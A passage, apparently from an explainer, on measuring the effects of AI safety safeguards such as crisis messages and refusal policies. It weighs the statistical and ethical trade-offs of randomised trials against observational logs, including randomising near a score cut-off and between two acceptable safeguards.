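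Differences between a trial's participants and other users matter when the effect depends on something the company hasn't recorded. Suppose the switch helps users in a crisis by 15 points and does nothing for anyone else. In group A, where a fifth of users are in a crisis, the average effect would be 3 points. If only 5% of the trial's participants were in a crisis, the trial would find an effect of less than 1 point. Reweighting participants by their recorded covariates wouldn't fix this, and neither would any of the methods for combining a trial with a log. Participants may also behave differently because they know they're in a study.

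Kireyev writes that a trial would measure the average effect of a change in refusal policy on consenting users, while the RAW method measures the effect on conversations that the model refused. Kireyev still prefers a trial for estimating population effects when one is possible.

### Whether to randomise a safeguard

The objection to randomising is strongest for crisis messages. A company that withholds them at random knows that some of the people who don't get one may be in danger, and it can hardly ask for consent in the middle of a crisis. Testing a refusal policy, as Kireyev notes, means deliberately answering risky prompts that the company would otherwise refuse. Those answers could help a user hurt someone who never agreed to take part in the experiment.

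Companies already apply safeguards to millions of people without good evidence that they help. Giving every user a new crisis message on the same day is also an experiment, but without a comparison group. If sudden refusals harm distressed people, as Ni and Yang argue, then introducing them for all users at once harms every distressed person who receives one.

In the hidden-crisis example, a trial with 2,600 users from group A would leave 1,300 of them without the switch, which would mean about 65 fewer good outcomes. If the company instead relied on the log and withdrew the switch, a million such users would have 50,000 fewer good outcomes than if it had extended the switch to everyone.

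These figures make a good case for a trial when a bad outcome is an unfinished task, but a much weaker one when it might be a suicide. Few people would accept a foreseeable death in the untreated group in return for better statistics. Doctors generally accept a trial only in equipoise, when the evidence doesn't clearly favour either treatment, so the dispute about safeguards is partly about how much is already known. A company that is sure a crisis message saves lives shouldn't withhold it, but logs are weak grounds for being sure when distress affects both who sees the message and who comes to harm.

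### Trials that leave the clearest cases alone

A company can avoid the worst of this problem by randomising only near the cut-off, where it is least sure of its rule's decisions. Suppose the safeguard comes on at a score of 0.5. The company could toss a coin for scores between 0.45 and 0.55 and keep the rule everywhere else, so users with very high scores would always get the safeguard.

Within this band, the company knows the propensity exactly, so hidden confounding can't bias the estimate and overlap is perfect. The coin toss also needs only a quarter as many users in the band as the straight-line comparison at a fixed cut-off. If a sudden jump from no chance to a coin toss seems arbitrary, the probability can rise gradually from 0.1 to 0.9 across the band, which keeps about 79% of the coin toss's precision. The log must store each decision's probability. The company should also make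 one draw per user and reuse it, or people will learn to resend a request until they get the answer they want.

Such a trial measures the effect only on borderline users, as does a comparison at a fixed cut-off, so it would miss the 30-point loss in virology in the invented log of 100,000 conversations.

Another option is to randomise between two safeguards that the company considers acceptable, such as a crisis message and a switch to a more careful model. Everyone gets a safeguard, so this trial can include people with high scores. It can't show whether either safeguard is better than none. If 62% of users do well with the message and 65% with the switch, the switch is better, but 70% might have done well with an ordinary answer. A company that has already ruled out doing nothing needs only the difference between the two safeguards.

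For misuse safeguards, a company could have specialists review flagged requests and randomise the fallback only for those they judge harmless. This would provide data on virology, where the log has almost no untreated users. With 200 such requests, half answered by the stronger model, the company could measure a 30-point loss to within about 13 points. The result would apply only to requests the reviewers approved, which may be easier than the technical questions for which virologists most need the stronger model.
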